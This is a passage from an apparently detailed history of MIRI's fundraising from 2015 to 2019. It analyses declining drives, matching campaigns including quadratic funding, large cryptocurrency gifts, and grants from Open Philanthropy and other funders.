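One explanation was the price of cryptocurrency, especially Ethereum's ether, which was much lower than in 2017. Some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for a better price. The lower price explains the drop from 2017 to 2018 very well. Donors gave roughly $850,000 in ordinary money in 2017 and $890,000 in 2018, so the whole decline between those two drives was in cryptocurrency. The price explains little of the further fall in 2019, because holders of cryptocurrency had given only about 6% of the 2018 total, less than $60,000.

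A decline in matching explains more of that fall. MIRI took part in three counterfactual matching campaigns in 2018, in which it would not have received the sponsors' money without other donors' gifts, but in only one in 2019. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), matching of all kinds supplied about 37% of the 2018 total. That is about $350,000, almost exactly the amount by which the total fell in 2019. MIRI still received some matching money in 2019, including from Facebook and donors' employers, so other causes must have contributed, but the decline in matching was probably the largest.

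MIRI also pointed out that one to four large donors often strongly affected each drive, and that many of them gave only once or sporadically. In 2019 it received no gift over $100,000 and only two over $50,000. One more gift of $367,575, the size of the second-largest individual donation in 2017, would have brought MIRI within about $30,000 of its goal. The decisions of a few donors may therefore be enough to explain a bad year.

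Two other reasons were changes already in effect by the 2018 drive. MIRI had adopted a policy of not publishing most of its new research, which several donors said made it harder for them to give, and a change in US tax law had led some supporters to adjust the size and timing of their gifts. Since the 2018 drive did well despite both, neither is a simple explanation for the drop. They could have had a delayed effect, though, if donors lost patience with the secrecy or began to save up several years' gifts and give them all at once.

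The last three reasons are harder to test. Some donors might have thought MIRI had grown so large that additional money would do less good. Some who had been "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs in order to donate, had moved into direct work on the problems they cared about. When supporters asked whether to give now or later, MIRI had tended to recommend now, which could have moved some gifts from 2019 into 2017 and 2018. All three would reduce the number of donors, and the count did fall by about a quarter from 2018. But MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one, and it had many more of them in 2019, so the true fall was smaller. MIRI's review does not include how many of its large donors from 2017 and 2018 gave nothing in 2019, which it would need to test the last reason.

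The shortfall did little harm, since it equaled only about three weeks of MIRI's planned spending for 2020. MIRI began that year with enough reserves for 1.2 to 1.4 years, slightly less than it had wanted, and said it could continue with most of its growth plans.

### The drives' share of income

The public fundraisers supplied most of MIRI's contributions in 2015 but only about an eighth in 2019. The table below uses MIRI's totals for 2015 to 2018 and its tax return for 2019. Where MIRI later revised a fundraiser's total, the table uses the revised figure.

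| Year | Raised in drives | Raised outside drives | Drives' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $960,159 | $623,950 | 61% |
| 2016 | $595,947 | $1,689,253 | 26% |
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | $3,344,875 | 43% |
| 2018 | $951,817 | About $4.15 million | 19% |
| 2019 | $601,120 | $3,947,161 | 13% |

The 2018 share is based on the total of just over $5.1 million in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). Using the higher figure on the tax return would make it 17%. The 2016 share is misleadingly low because MIRI held no drive that December. Adding the December gifts, most of which would have counted toward a winter drive in earlier years, raises it to about 45%. With this adjustment, the share fell more steadily than it appears to in the table, changing little between 2016 and 2017 and dropping sharply afterward.

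Most of the new money came from a few very large contributions. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy grant and the $1.01 million cryptocurrency gift together made up about two-thirds of what MIRI raised outside the drive. In 2018 MIRI received $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.02 million from an anonymous ether investor, together well over half of what it raised outside that year's drive.

The number of donors and the average gift changed little from drive to drive. Apart from the small winter drive of 2015, each drive attracted roughly 250 to 350 donors, and apart from 2017, the average gift was between $2,000 and $2,800. MIRI's supporters were loyal and fairly generous, but their number grew much more slowly than the organization's costs. The two drives of 2015 raised enough to cover 58% of that year's spending, while the 2019 drive raised enough to cover about 10%. MIRI's next drive,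 six years later, again had about 350 donors.

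## Matching campaigns and donation channels

MIRI's own fundraisers stopped relying on matching in 2015, but its supporters kept finding outsiders who would add to their gifts. Money from all matching grew almost fivefold in 2017 and rose slightly in 2018, according to MIRI's review of 2018. Earlier matching campaigns had relied on a few rich supporters. In winter 2013, for example, MIRI (2013) announced that Thiel would match every gift dollar for dollar. He would also pay three dollars for every dollar from people who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. The later sponsors were employers, poker players, Facebook and a cryptocurrency company, all of whom offered money to many charities at once.

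### Employers

In employer matching, an employee gives to a registered charity and the company adds its own money, up to a limit it chooses. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, the paper behind one of the campaigns described below, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) mention that one of their employers matched up to $15,000 a year per full-time employee. In comments on MIRI's summer 2015 appeal, a donor reported giving $25,000 and expecting another $6,000 from an employer.

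MIRI received over $180,000 through employer matching programs in 2016, its highest total up to then, and use of the programs had grown by 17% in a year (MIRI's review of 2016). The $180,000 probably includes the employees' own gifts, because if companies alone had paid it, a nearly fivefold rise would have brought matching to almost $900,000 in 2017, when the largest match MIRI reported was $300,000. Employers added over $62,000 during the 2018 fundraiser.

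### The poker players and REG

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) raised donations from professional poker players and ran matching campaigns for them. A group including the players Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov founded it in 2014 as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a European charity. The foundation's *Annual Review 2017* (2017) reports that REG had raised just over $1 million for various charities in 2017 before that year's big December campaign.

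The poker player Dan Smith and the brothers Tom and Martin Crowley, who played fantasy sports for a living, sponsored the December campaign. MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017) states that they would match gifts to any of ten charities dollar for dollar until noon on December 31, up to $1 million in total and $300,000 for MIRI. MIRI's donors reached the $300,000 cap within two weeks, and the sponsors paid in cryptocurrency. According to Card Player, a poker magazine, donors to the whole campaign had used up $2 million in pledged matching by December 28, twice the original limit, and another player, Fedor Holz, then offered $250,000 more.

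In 2018 the sponsors' campaign, now called the Double Up Drive, began with one pool of $940,000 for eight charities working on near-term problems and another of $200,000 for MIRI and REG to share. The fantasy sports player Aaron Merchak backed the smaller pool. Tom Crowley later won a fantasy football championship and added $1.127 million to the drive. When the money ran out a day early, Martin Crowley matched all donations made on the last day. MIRI's donors had $229,000 matched, more than the entire $200,000 pool. MIRI thanked both Merchak and Martin Crowley for matching its gifts, so Martin Crowley's money probably covered the excess.

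REG also brought MIRI money without matching. In 2015, REG and its parent foundation together supplied at least $137,023 (MIRI's review of 2015). In 2016, REG gave $93,548 directly, and its support came to nearly $150,000 including gifts that passed through the foundation, many of them on REG's advice. In 2018, the online poker company PokerStars gave $115,000 through REG. Muehlhauser had given up trying to raise money from strangers in 2014. REG now did some of that fundraising for MIRI, among people used to betting large sums on uncertain outcomes.

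### Facebook's fifteen seconds

On Giving Tuesday in November 2018, Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million in matching to almost any US charity that could receive gifts on Facebook. They matched gifts dollar for dollar in the order they arrived, up to $20,000 per donor and $250,000 per charity. Each gift was limited to about $2,500, so a donor had to give eight times to get the full match. The pool ran out in the sixteenth second, whereas a $2 million pool had lasted 86 seconds in 2017. By the time it ran out, 11 of MIRI's donors had made 20 gifts totaling $40,072, which was 66% of what MIRI's supporters gave on Facebook that day.

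In *Facebook Donation Match* (2018), Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) reported that he could make eight donations in about eight seconds when he rehearsed, and that on the day he got the full $20,000 in matching funds. The next year, MIRI's *Giving Tuesday 2019* (2019) told supporters to synchronize their clocks, test their credit cards and open a browser tab for each gift, with the donate button ready to click at 5 a.m. in California. Facebook had lowered the matching limit per charity to $100,000, which MIRI hoped to reach. The matching funds ran out in less than 14 seconds, and MIRI secured $45,915 of them. Together, the gifts and matching funds made up a fifth of MIRI's 2019 fundraising drive.

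### WeTrust and quadratic funding

WeTrust ran a website called Spring for giving cryptocurrency to charities. It first planned to match 100% of every gift in ether (ETH), up to $100,000, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Donation Platform WeTrust Spring Offers Matching Campaign Through Giving Tuesday* (2018). By late November, it instead planned to divide 500 ETH, worth about $53,000, among 18 charities by a rule that heavily favored those with more donors, as MIRI (2018) told its supporters. Gifts had to be at least 0.1 ETH, or about $11, to qualify.

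The rule came from the paper by Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, who first called it Liberal Radicalism. It is now better known as quadratic funding. Buterin was also an adviser to WeTrust and had been the largest donor to MIRI's 2017 drive. If donors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂, … cₙ, the project's ideal total is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The sponsor pays the difference between F and what the donors gave. For one gift of 100 ETH, F is also 100 and the sponsor adds nothing. For 100 gifts of 1 ETH, F is 100², or 10,000, and the sponsor adds 9,900. In general, when n donors give equal amounts, F is n times their combined gifts. Doubling every gift doubles F, while doubling the number of donors quadruples it.

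Buterin and colleagues designed the rule for projects that benefit many people a little. Such projects get too little money when people decide alone whether to give, because each counts only their own benefit. Under the rule, an extra dollar from donor i raises the project's funding by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars. Donor i therefore keeps giving until one more dollar of funding is worth only √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) dollars to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all the donors, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly a dollar to the group, which is what economists mean by the right amount. The proof assumes that donors act independently and that the sponsor can pay the full difference.

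WeTrust reported that MIRI came first with 64 qualifying donations totaling 147.751 ETH, and the Lupus Foundation second with 22 totaling 23.851 ETH. The table shows what each charity would get under the rule if all its gifts had been the same size.

| Charity | Donations | Amount given | Ideal total | Ideal match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 64 | 147.751 ETH | 9,456 ETH | 9,308 ETH |
| Lupus Foundation | 22 | 23.851 ETH | 525 ETH | 501 ETH |

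MIRI's supporters gave about 6.2 times as much as the Lupus Foundation's and made 2.9 times as many donations. The rule multiplies these two ratios, so MIRI's ideal total is 18 times as large. Fully matching the two charities' gifts, which were worth about $18,000, would have cost more than $1 million. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out that the money the rule requires grows with the square of the number of donors, which makes this a general problem.

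Buterin and colleagues deal with a limited budget by paying every project the same fraction of its ideal match. If the two charities had shared the 500 ETH, that fraction would have been about 5.1%, with 474 ETH (95%) going to MIRI and 26 ETH to the Lupus Foundation. Matching in proportion to the amounts donated would have given MIRI 86%. MIRI actually received over 91%, with 16 other charities also competing, which is roughly what one would expect from the equal-gift calculation.

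The real gifts were certainly unequal, since MIRI had encouraged people to make minimum gifts to raise the match rate on larger ones. For a given number of donors and a given sum, equal gifts produce the highest possible ideal total. MIRI's lowest possible ideal total is about 1,012 ETH, which would come from 63 gifts of 0.1 ETH and one of 141.451 ETH. Even then, MIRI's ideal match would be larger than the highest possible one for the Lupus Foundation. These calculations assume that every donation came from a different person, because the rule combines one person's gifts before taking the square root.

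WeTrust's exact formula is uncertain, though some of MIRI's supporters spent considerable effort trying to work it out. WeTrust also seems not to have paid out the whole pool. At the price MIRI quoted, 91% of 500 ETH would have been worth about $48,000, but MIRI reported receiving just over $31,000 in total from the campaign. Matching made up 37% of the drive's total, or about $352,000, and the other matches came to about $331,000, which leaves only about $21,000 for WeTrust's. Perhaps WeTrust limited the combined match to what donors had given, as in its first plan, and used the new rule only to divide it. MIRI's match and its supporters' gifts would then have been worth at least $32,000 together, close to the reported figure, but this is a guess.

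The rule still favors projects with many donors. In a 2026 campaign for internet freedom by the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, a browser that raised $1,962 from 63 donors had drawn $83,325 in matching funds. A help desk for Iranians that raised $2,502 from 13 donors had drawn $13,076.

### Tax-deductible routes for foreign donors

Donors outside the United States gave about 20% of MIRI's contributions in 2016, generally without the tax deduction that Americans could claim. Other charities got around this by accepting deductible gifts in the donor's own country and passing the money on. In Canada, Rethink Charity did this through its RC Forward service. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018) reports that the charity had just processed a gift of C$1.35 million to MIRI, about two-thirds of everything it had passed on to charities up to then. This was almost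 certainly the $1.02 million that MIRI received that year from an anonymous investor in Canada, which was nearly three times all the matching in the 2018 drive.

The Effective Altruism Foundation did the same for donors in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. It could not legally promise to forward a gift to the donor's chosen charity, but it always gave great weight to the donor's wishes. The foundation's *Review of fundraising activities of EAF in 2018* estimates the share of donations that people gave only because of the tax deduction. For a donor with a marginal tax rate of t, it puts this share at 1 − √(1 − t), which is about 18% for a typical German donor with a rate of 33%. The estimate for all the foundation's donors was 15.5% of the money, or about $386,000 across all the charities it supported.

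This is probably too low. The foundation assumed that a given percentage fall in the price of giving raises gifts by the same percentage, but it used the donor's whole outlay as the price, whereas economists normally use the after-tax cost of each dollar given. With that price and the same assumption, donors would spend the same amount of their own money either way and the charity would gain the entire tax saving, so the German share would be 33%. The foundation was unsure of its method and expected the true effect to be larger, because some donors would otherwise have switched to charities that were tax-deductible at home.

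### How much of the matching was new money

A sponsor can honor every term of a match even when the public's gifts don't change the total the charity receives. In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* (2015), Kaufman gave the example of a foundation that has decided to fill a charity's $5 million funding gap. It matches gifts from the public up to $2.5 million and then pays whatever is still missing. If the public gives $100,000, the foundation pays $100,000 in matching and $4.8 million afterward. If the public gives $1 million, the foundation pays $1 million in matching and $3 million afterward. The charity gets $5 million in both cases.

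Most of the sponsors in MIRI's 2018 drive gave amounts that depended on what individual donors did. Employers gave only when their employees did, and Facebook's matching money would have gone to other charities within seconds if MIRI's donors had not claimed it. WeTrust's match also depended on donors' choices. These sources supplied roughly $123,000, or 13% of the drive, nearly all of which MIRI would not otherwise have received.

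It is harder to judge how much of the poker players' $229,000 was new money. Tom Crowley had promised half his winnings to charity before the championship began, according to RotoGrinders' *$2M DraftKings Fantasy Football World Championship Winner Pledged Half to Charity*. Smith told Card Player that the brothers thought they could do the most good by winning at fantasy sports and giving the money away. They would clearly have given a great deal without matching, though perhaps not to MIRI. Merchak had specifically supported the pool for MIRI and REG, so he might have given MIRI some of that money anyway. Depending on what he and Martin Crowley would have done without matching, sponsors' new money made up between about 13% and 37% of the drive.

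Matching could also have led MIRI's supporters to give more themselves. The Effective Altruism Foundation examined this for the whole Double Up Drive, in which donors and sponsors each gave $2.72 million. It looked at the giving history of everyone who gave $10,000 or more, and asked some of them and their charities about it. Where it had no information, it assumed that 10% of a gift was new. The average was 15%, and the foundation applied this to the smaller donors. Its final total implies a slightly higher share, nearly 20% of the donors' money. At these rates, MIRI's supporters gave only about $35,000 to $45,000 more because of the drive. The foundation counted all the sponsors' money as new because the sponsors had learned about effective altruism through REG. That supports REG's claim to have raised the money, but does not show whether the sponsors would have given it without matching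 other donors' gifts.

Meer (2016) noted in *Does Fundraising Create New Giving?* that little was known about whether fundraising increases total giving or just moves it between causes. One MIRI supporter tried to address this concern in the summer of 2015, when he offered to match five gifts of exactly $1,001. He said he was unlikely to donate the money soon otherwise, which he hoped would satisfy "the donation-matching skeptics". Other donors took up all five matches.

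Matching also transfers part of the sponsor's decision to the donors. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016) from a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali give this as a reason for GiveWell to avoid matching, since individual donors might not share the main funder's preferences. This transfer helped MIRI. Kaufman observed that Facebook was in effect distributing money according to how organized a charity's donors were, and WeTrust's rule also rewarded a community that could get many people to give at once. Neither company had to form an opinion of MIRI's research. But the two matches together brought MIRI only about $60,000 in 2018, roughly 1% of its contributions that year. The poker players, who had chosen MIRI as one of the few charities they would match, paid far more.

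## Cryptocurrency gifts

The three poker players who matched gifts to MIRI in December 2017 did so in bitcoin, and other donors also gave cryptocurrency that year. By MIRI's count, cryptocurrency made up about 42% of its 2017 contributions, nearly all of it from five gifts. In 2013, McCaleb's XRP had made up 33% of contributions. Two cryptocurrency gifts in 2021 brought in almost $20 million, slightly more than all of MIRI's contributions from 2015 to 2019.

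The table lists the largest of these gifts and the price of one coin at the time. The 2017 and 2018 prices are rounded market prices. The 2021 prices are the value of the coins divided by the number MIRI reported.

| Date | Donor | Value | Currency | Price of one coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 30, 2017 | Anonymous investor | $1.01 million | Ether | About $230 |
| Late December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | Ether | About $750 |
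| December 2017 | Christian Calderon | $367,575 | Bitcoin | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| December 2017 | Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley | $295,899 | Bitcoin | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| December 2017 | Marius van Voorden | $59,251 | Bitcoin | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| Mid-2018 | Anonymous investor in Canada | $1.02 million | Probably ether | About $500 in June |
| May 2021 | Anonymous investor | $15,592,829 | MKR | $5,196 |
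| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | Ether | $4,170 |

### How a price boom turns into gifts

Roberts (2018), in *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says*, reported that bitcoin rose from $1,000 in January 2017 to nearly $20,000 in December. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, rose even faster, from about $8 to about $750. Ether worth $10,000 at the start of the year was therefore worth more than $900,000 at the end. People with such gains can make gifts they could not have afforded a year earlier, and have some reason to give before the price falls again.

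US tax law adds a second incentive, because donors owe tax on the gain when they sell cryptocurrency but not when they give it to a charity. If a donor bought bitcoin for $5,000 some years ago and it is now worth $100,000, selling it would incur a 20% tax on the $95,000 gain, or $19,000, leaving $81,000 to give. Donating the bitcoin directly would give the charity the full $100,000. A donor who has held the coins for more than a year can also deduct their full value from taxable income, within yearly limits.

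The advantage grows with the boom. If the price has risen from P₀ to P and the tax rate on gains is t, selling first would use up this share of the gift:

t × (1 − P₀/P)

At a 20% rate, tax on a sale would take 10% of the proceeds if the price has doubled and 19% if it has risen twentyfold. That share can never exceed the tax rate, so avoiding the tax can make a gift somewhat larger but cannot explain one that is ten or a hundred times what the donor could have afforded before.

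Donors gave nearly $70 million in cryptocurrency through Fidelity Charitable in 2017, up from $7 million the year before. Americans use the fund to give to other charities, and Roberts put the number of nonprofits it helps to support at more than 255,000. MIRI received about $2.5 million in cryptocurrency that year, which was more than the $2.1 million it spent and equal to around 3.5% of the cryptocurrency given through Fidelity Charitable.

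The American tax rule had little to do with MIRI's largest gifts, however, because most of those donors were not American. Foreign donors' share of MIRI's contributions rose from 20% in 2016 to 42% in 2017, and MIRI attributed most of the increase to the $1.01 million gift, so that donor must have lived abroad. The investor who gave $1.02 million in 2018 was in Canada, where Buterin grew up. These donors probably gave mainly because their wealth had jumped.

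### The gifts of 2017

The first large gift came on May 30. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) called it a "surprise" donation from an Ethereum investor and the largest single contribution MIRI had received. By then, the price of ether had risen more than twentyfold since January. MIRI later described 2017 as an outlier caused by cryptocurrency gifts "during a market high in December". Most of the money fits that description, but about two-fifths arrived in May, earlier in the boom.

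The other four gifts in the table for that year came during the December fundraiser and total just under $1.5 million. Cryptocurrency made up 66% of the money raised in that fundraiser, or about $1.65 million, so smaller holders must have given roughly $165,000 more. Buterin's gift arrived toward the very end of the month. By then bitcoin had fallen well below its peak, but ether was still close to its highest price up to that point.

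### What MIRI would have raised without cryptocurrency

MIRI calculated that it would have raised about $3.4 million in 2017 without the cryptocurrency, which is 1.5 times its 2016 total. The $3.4 million may be a little high. The May gift and 66% of the December drive add up to about $2.66 million, or 46% of the year's contributions, rather than the 42% MIRI reported. That would leave $3.19 million, 1.4 times the 2016 total. MIRI published the 66% figure in January 2018 and the 42% figure almost a year later, so it may have corrected its records in between.

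Much of the remaining growth came from Open Philanthropy's larger grant. MIRI's income from all sources other than Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency rose from $1.79 million to between $1.94 million and $2.14 million, an increase of 8% to 20%, while its total income grew more than two and a half times.

Subtracting every cryptocurrency gift also overstates what the boom added. Smith and the Crowleys had promised to match donations and could have paid in dollars, and Buterin might have given something in a year when ether was flat. But MIRI's percentages count only gifts made in cryptocurrency, so they leave out any gifts from people who sold coins and donated the proceeds, and any dollars from companies that made their money in the same market. One such company is Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which MIRI credits with $132,226 in total, without giving dates.

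MIRI could have managed without the cryptocurrency, which mainly gave it room to spend more than planned. Without it, MIRI's net assets at the end of 2017 would have been about $5.2 million instead of $7.6 million. That would have covered almost 1.9 years at the $2.8 million it planned to spend in 2018, though it might have planned to spend less without the May gift.

### The slump of 2018 and 2019

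Cryptocurrency gifts fell by about $1.2 million in 2018, to 23% of contributions. MIRI's total income fell by only about $700,000, because income from other sources rose by about $500,000. About 86% of the year's cryptocurrency came from the Canadian donor, whom MIRI called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2". That person's $1.02 million was the largest gift MIRI had received from an individual. All other cryptocurrency donors together gave about $160,000, compared with about $1.45 million in 2017, excluding the $1.01 million gift.

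The Canadian gift partly fits the link with prices. MIRI had it by the middle of 2018, when ether had fallen by more than half from its January peak of about $1,400 but still cost twice as much as in May 2017. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 09/2018* (2018) mentions a second cryptocurrency gift, worth nearly C$1.6 million, that the charity had referred to the Against Malaria Foundation. People who had become rich from cryptocurrency were giving to several of the causes that effective altruists recommend, and AI did not always get the most.

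The winter drive brought in less than $60,000 in cryptocurrency, perhaps over half of it through WeTrust. MIRI blamed lower prices, but donors must also have given far fewer coins. Ether had lost about 85% of its value and bitcoin about 75% since the end of the previous drive, yet the same number of coins as in December 2017 would still have been worth roughly $250,000 to $400,000.

Two things could explain this. Some of the 2017 donors were probably never going to give every year. Calderon's lifetime total on MIRI's list of contributors is $367,574, within a dollar of his 2017 gift. Van Voorden's is $71,461, which includes at most about $12,000 beyond his 2017 gift. Others may have been holding back, like the donors who told MIRI in 2019 that they were waiting for a better ether price.

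The donors who waited turned out to be right about the price. Someone with 1,000 ether could have given MIRI about $750,000 at the end of 2017, about $130,000 at the end of 2019, or $4.2 million in May 2021. MIRI also lost little by the delay, since it still had ample reserves. Waiting can still look irrational, because a coin that has fallen by 85% has no particular tendency to climb back, and a donor who thinks MIRI's work is urgent should care more about when the money arrives than about the old peak. The risk for a charity is that a waiting donor may lose interest, or lose the coins, before the price recovers.

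In its review of 2018, MIRI thought gifts of cryptocurrency might recover if prices kept rebounding in 2019. The price of bitcoin roughly doubled from December 2018 to December 2019, but ether, which MIRI's largest cryptocurrency donors had mostly held, ended 2019 at about the price where it had started.

### The gifts of 2021

In May 2021, during the next and much larger boom, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* announced a gift of 3,001 MKR from an anonymous investor. Holders of MKR, a token, vote on how to run MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a cryptocurrency meant to stay at one dollar. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829.

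The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. The 2017 gifts had no such schedule, and MIRI increased its spending quickly after receiving them. Selling the tokens removed the risk that a fall in their price would wipe out the later installments.

Buterin's gift came the day before the announcement and surprised MIRI. He gave 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159, 5.7 times the value of his December 2017 gift. Ether's price was about $750 in late December 2017, so the earlier gift must have been about 1,000 ether. He gave almost the same number of coins both times, so nearly all of the increase came from the price. This is the clearest case of the boom making a gift larger without any sign that the donor had come to value MIRI more.

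Buterin has made no recorded gifts to MIRI since. His total on the list of contributors was $5,411,216 in both November 2021 and April 2026. About $269,000 of that was separate from the two large gifts and may include matching money, which MIRI counts in donors' totals.

MIRI wrote in 2026 that it had historically received substantial support from donors linked to cryptocurrency "during boom years", and that a downturn in late 2025 might have reduced such gifts to its December 2025 fundraiser. However, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026. This was probably the Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists among its largest contributors with the year 2026. People who bought cryptocurrency early can remain very rich after prices fall, so large gifts are still possible in a downturn.

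### Which anonymous donor came back?

MIRI has given two accounts of who made the MKR gift. The 2021 announcement identifies the donor as the cryptocurrency investor who gave $1.01 million in ether in 2017. But MIRI's financial records page lists among its largest contributors one anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 and "a different" one who gave in 2017, which would mean the MKR donor was the Canadian.

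The two accounts cannot both be right. The two earlier donors would be easy to confuse, because both were anonymous Ethereum investors from outside the United States and their gifts differed by only about $10,000. The announcement is more specific, giving the amount as well as the year. The list is more likely to be correct, because whoever wrote it had to separate the two donors deliberately, and MIRI has kept the distinction while updating the page as late as 2026. MIRI could still have introduced the error in the list.

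Which of the two donors returned doesn't affect the record for 2015 to 2019, when one person gave $1.01 million in 2017 and another gave $1.02 million in 2018. The returning donor's total is about $16.6 million either way. The question matters more for judging how lasting each donor's support was, because one later gave fifteen times as much and the other has no further gift on record.

### Did the boom create supporters?

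Many people who already knew about MIRI were unusually well placed to profit from bitcoin. Wei Dai, one of the first people bitcoin's inventor contacted, wrote often on LessWrong. So did Hal Finney, the first person other than the inventor to make a bitcoin transaction. Scott Alexander's *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018) dates the first LessWrong post about making money from bitcoin to early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. Gwern, one of the site's best-known writers, predicted that a coin might someday be worth more than $10,000.

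Alexander had surveyed readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, and used those who had come from LessWrong as a stand-in for longtime LessWrong regulars. Of this group, 15% had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency by December 2017, compared with 9% of all his readers, and 3% had made more than $100,000. He thought this was a mediocre result for people who had heard the case for bitcoin so early, but it was very good for MIRI. Most of the larger donors Muehlhauser surveyed in 2014 had found the institute through Yudkowsky's blog posts, so even a small group of newly rich LessWrong readers could change its finances. The figures are self-reported, and people who had made money may have been more likely to answer.

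Alexander also noticed that the community was unusually fond of bets that would probably fail but could pay off enormously. He gave bitcoin and concern about superintelligent AI as examples. If he was right, this fondness led some people to buy bitcoin early and to take MIRI seriously, and the boom then gave them money to donate to it.

Buterin became interested in AI safety before he made most of his fortune. In July 2016, when ether cost about $11 and his large gift was still well over a year away, he published an essay arguing that cryptocurrency designers and AI safety researchers face essentially the same problem. Both have to control something clever with rules that are simple and hard to change. A cryptocurrency has to keep ingenious people from exploiting its rules, and a superintelligent machine could exploit a badly written goal in the same way. Jaan Tallinn, a longtime donor to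 MIRI and one of its main supporters, had commented on a draft.

The essay shows Buterin's interest in the problem but does not explain why he chose MIRI. He discussed that choice in September 2019 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. According to the transcript, *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he considered the danger from AI "plausible enough to be concerned about" and was glad that a group was laying the groundwork before many more people became worried. MIRI was the only AI risk organization he had funded by then, and one of four main charities he named, along with two that help poor people and one that works on extending life.

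He called himself an outsider who found it hard to tell serious projects from those of "overexcited idealists", and he said that MIRI had critics. He also wanted people to pursue formal theory and work on existing AI systems at the same time, since nobody knew which approach would turn out to matter. He said all this almost two years later, so his account may be more orderly than his thinking was at the time of the gift.

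Calderon's reasons for giving are much harder to determine. MIRI's newsletter described him and van Voorden as bitcoin investors and did not explain why they gave. Calderon's only recorded contribution came at the height of the boom, which is consistent with either someone who became a supporter because of new wealth or a longtime LessWrong reader who could finally afford to give.

About 42% of the roughly $2.5 million in the five gifts of 2017 came from Buterin and the poker players. The players reached MIRI through REG, which had been raising money for it since 2015. The other 58% came from people whose earlier views are unknown, mostly from the anonymous investor in May. So the boom enlarged or sped up support that already had some basis for a large part of the money, and it is impossible to say whether it did so for the rest.

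New wealth alone does not seem to have been enough to prompt donations. Buterin complained in the same interview that many people with cryptocurrency fortunes were content to hold them or spend them on expensive things. When Wiblin asked how to get more of them to give, Buterin suggested continuing to spread the ideas of effective altruism, which he had himself picked up, probably from the internet.

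## Grants from foundations and grantmaking funds

Most of MIRI's institutional funding between 2015 and 2019 came from the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Long-Term Future Fund. BERI is a small nonprofit that supports researchers working on threats to humanity's survival. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from the public and lets appointed managers choose the recipients. Open Philanthropy promised MIRI $7.05 million in these years, far more than the other three combined.

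| Funder | Awarded | Amount promised | When paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $336,060 in three grants | $166,943 in 2015, $83,309 in 2016, the rest due in 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 | $500,000 | 2016 |
| BERI | September and December 2017 | $200,000 in two grants | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | $1.25 million in 2017 and in 2018, the same due in 2019 |
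| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | $150,000 | 2018 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | July 2018 | $488,994 | August 2018 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | November 2018 | $40,000 | November 2018 |
| Open Philanthropy | February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Over two years |
| Long-Term Future Fund | March 2019 | $50,000 | March 2019 |

### The Future of Life Institute's competition

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a competition for research on AI safety and awarded MIRI $250,000 over three years for agent foundations. MIRI also administered two smaller grants from the competition, $49,310 for AI Impacts and $36,750 for Ramana Kumar, who was using a program that checks mathematical proofs to study how a system can reason about itself.

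MIRI received $166,943 from the institute in 2015 and expected about $80,000 in each of the next two years. These figures are consistent if MIRI received both smaller grants in full in 2015. The main grant would then have provided about $81,000 that year, or 5% of MIRI's contributions.

MIRI's account of the grants does not mention who judged the proposals or why they chose this one. Tallinn was a founder of the institute and a longtime donor to MIRI, so the two organizations already knew each other well, but nothing in the record suggests he influenced the award.

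The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley also awarded MIRI $75,000 for a project with Stuart Russell on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them. MIRI could not use the grant. It reported in its review of 2016 that the project ended because it had failed to fill a required postdoctoral position in time. Russell later received a large grant from Open Philanthropy to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which studies the same problem.

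### Open Philanthropy's first grant

Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey, and Holden Karnofsky made Open Philanthropy's decision on the 2016 grant. Beckstead was the program officer who led the investigation, and Karnofsky had publicly criticized the institute four years earlier. The three found MIRI's work especially hard to judge because it often fell outside any established academic field, so Open Philanthropy organized an extensive review.

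MIRI chose five recent results for the review. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favored work by newer staff, to show what additional researchers might contribute. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

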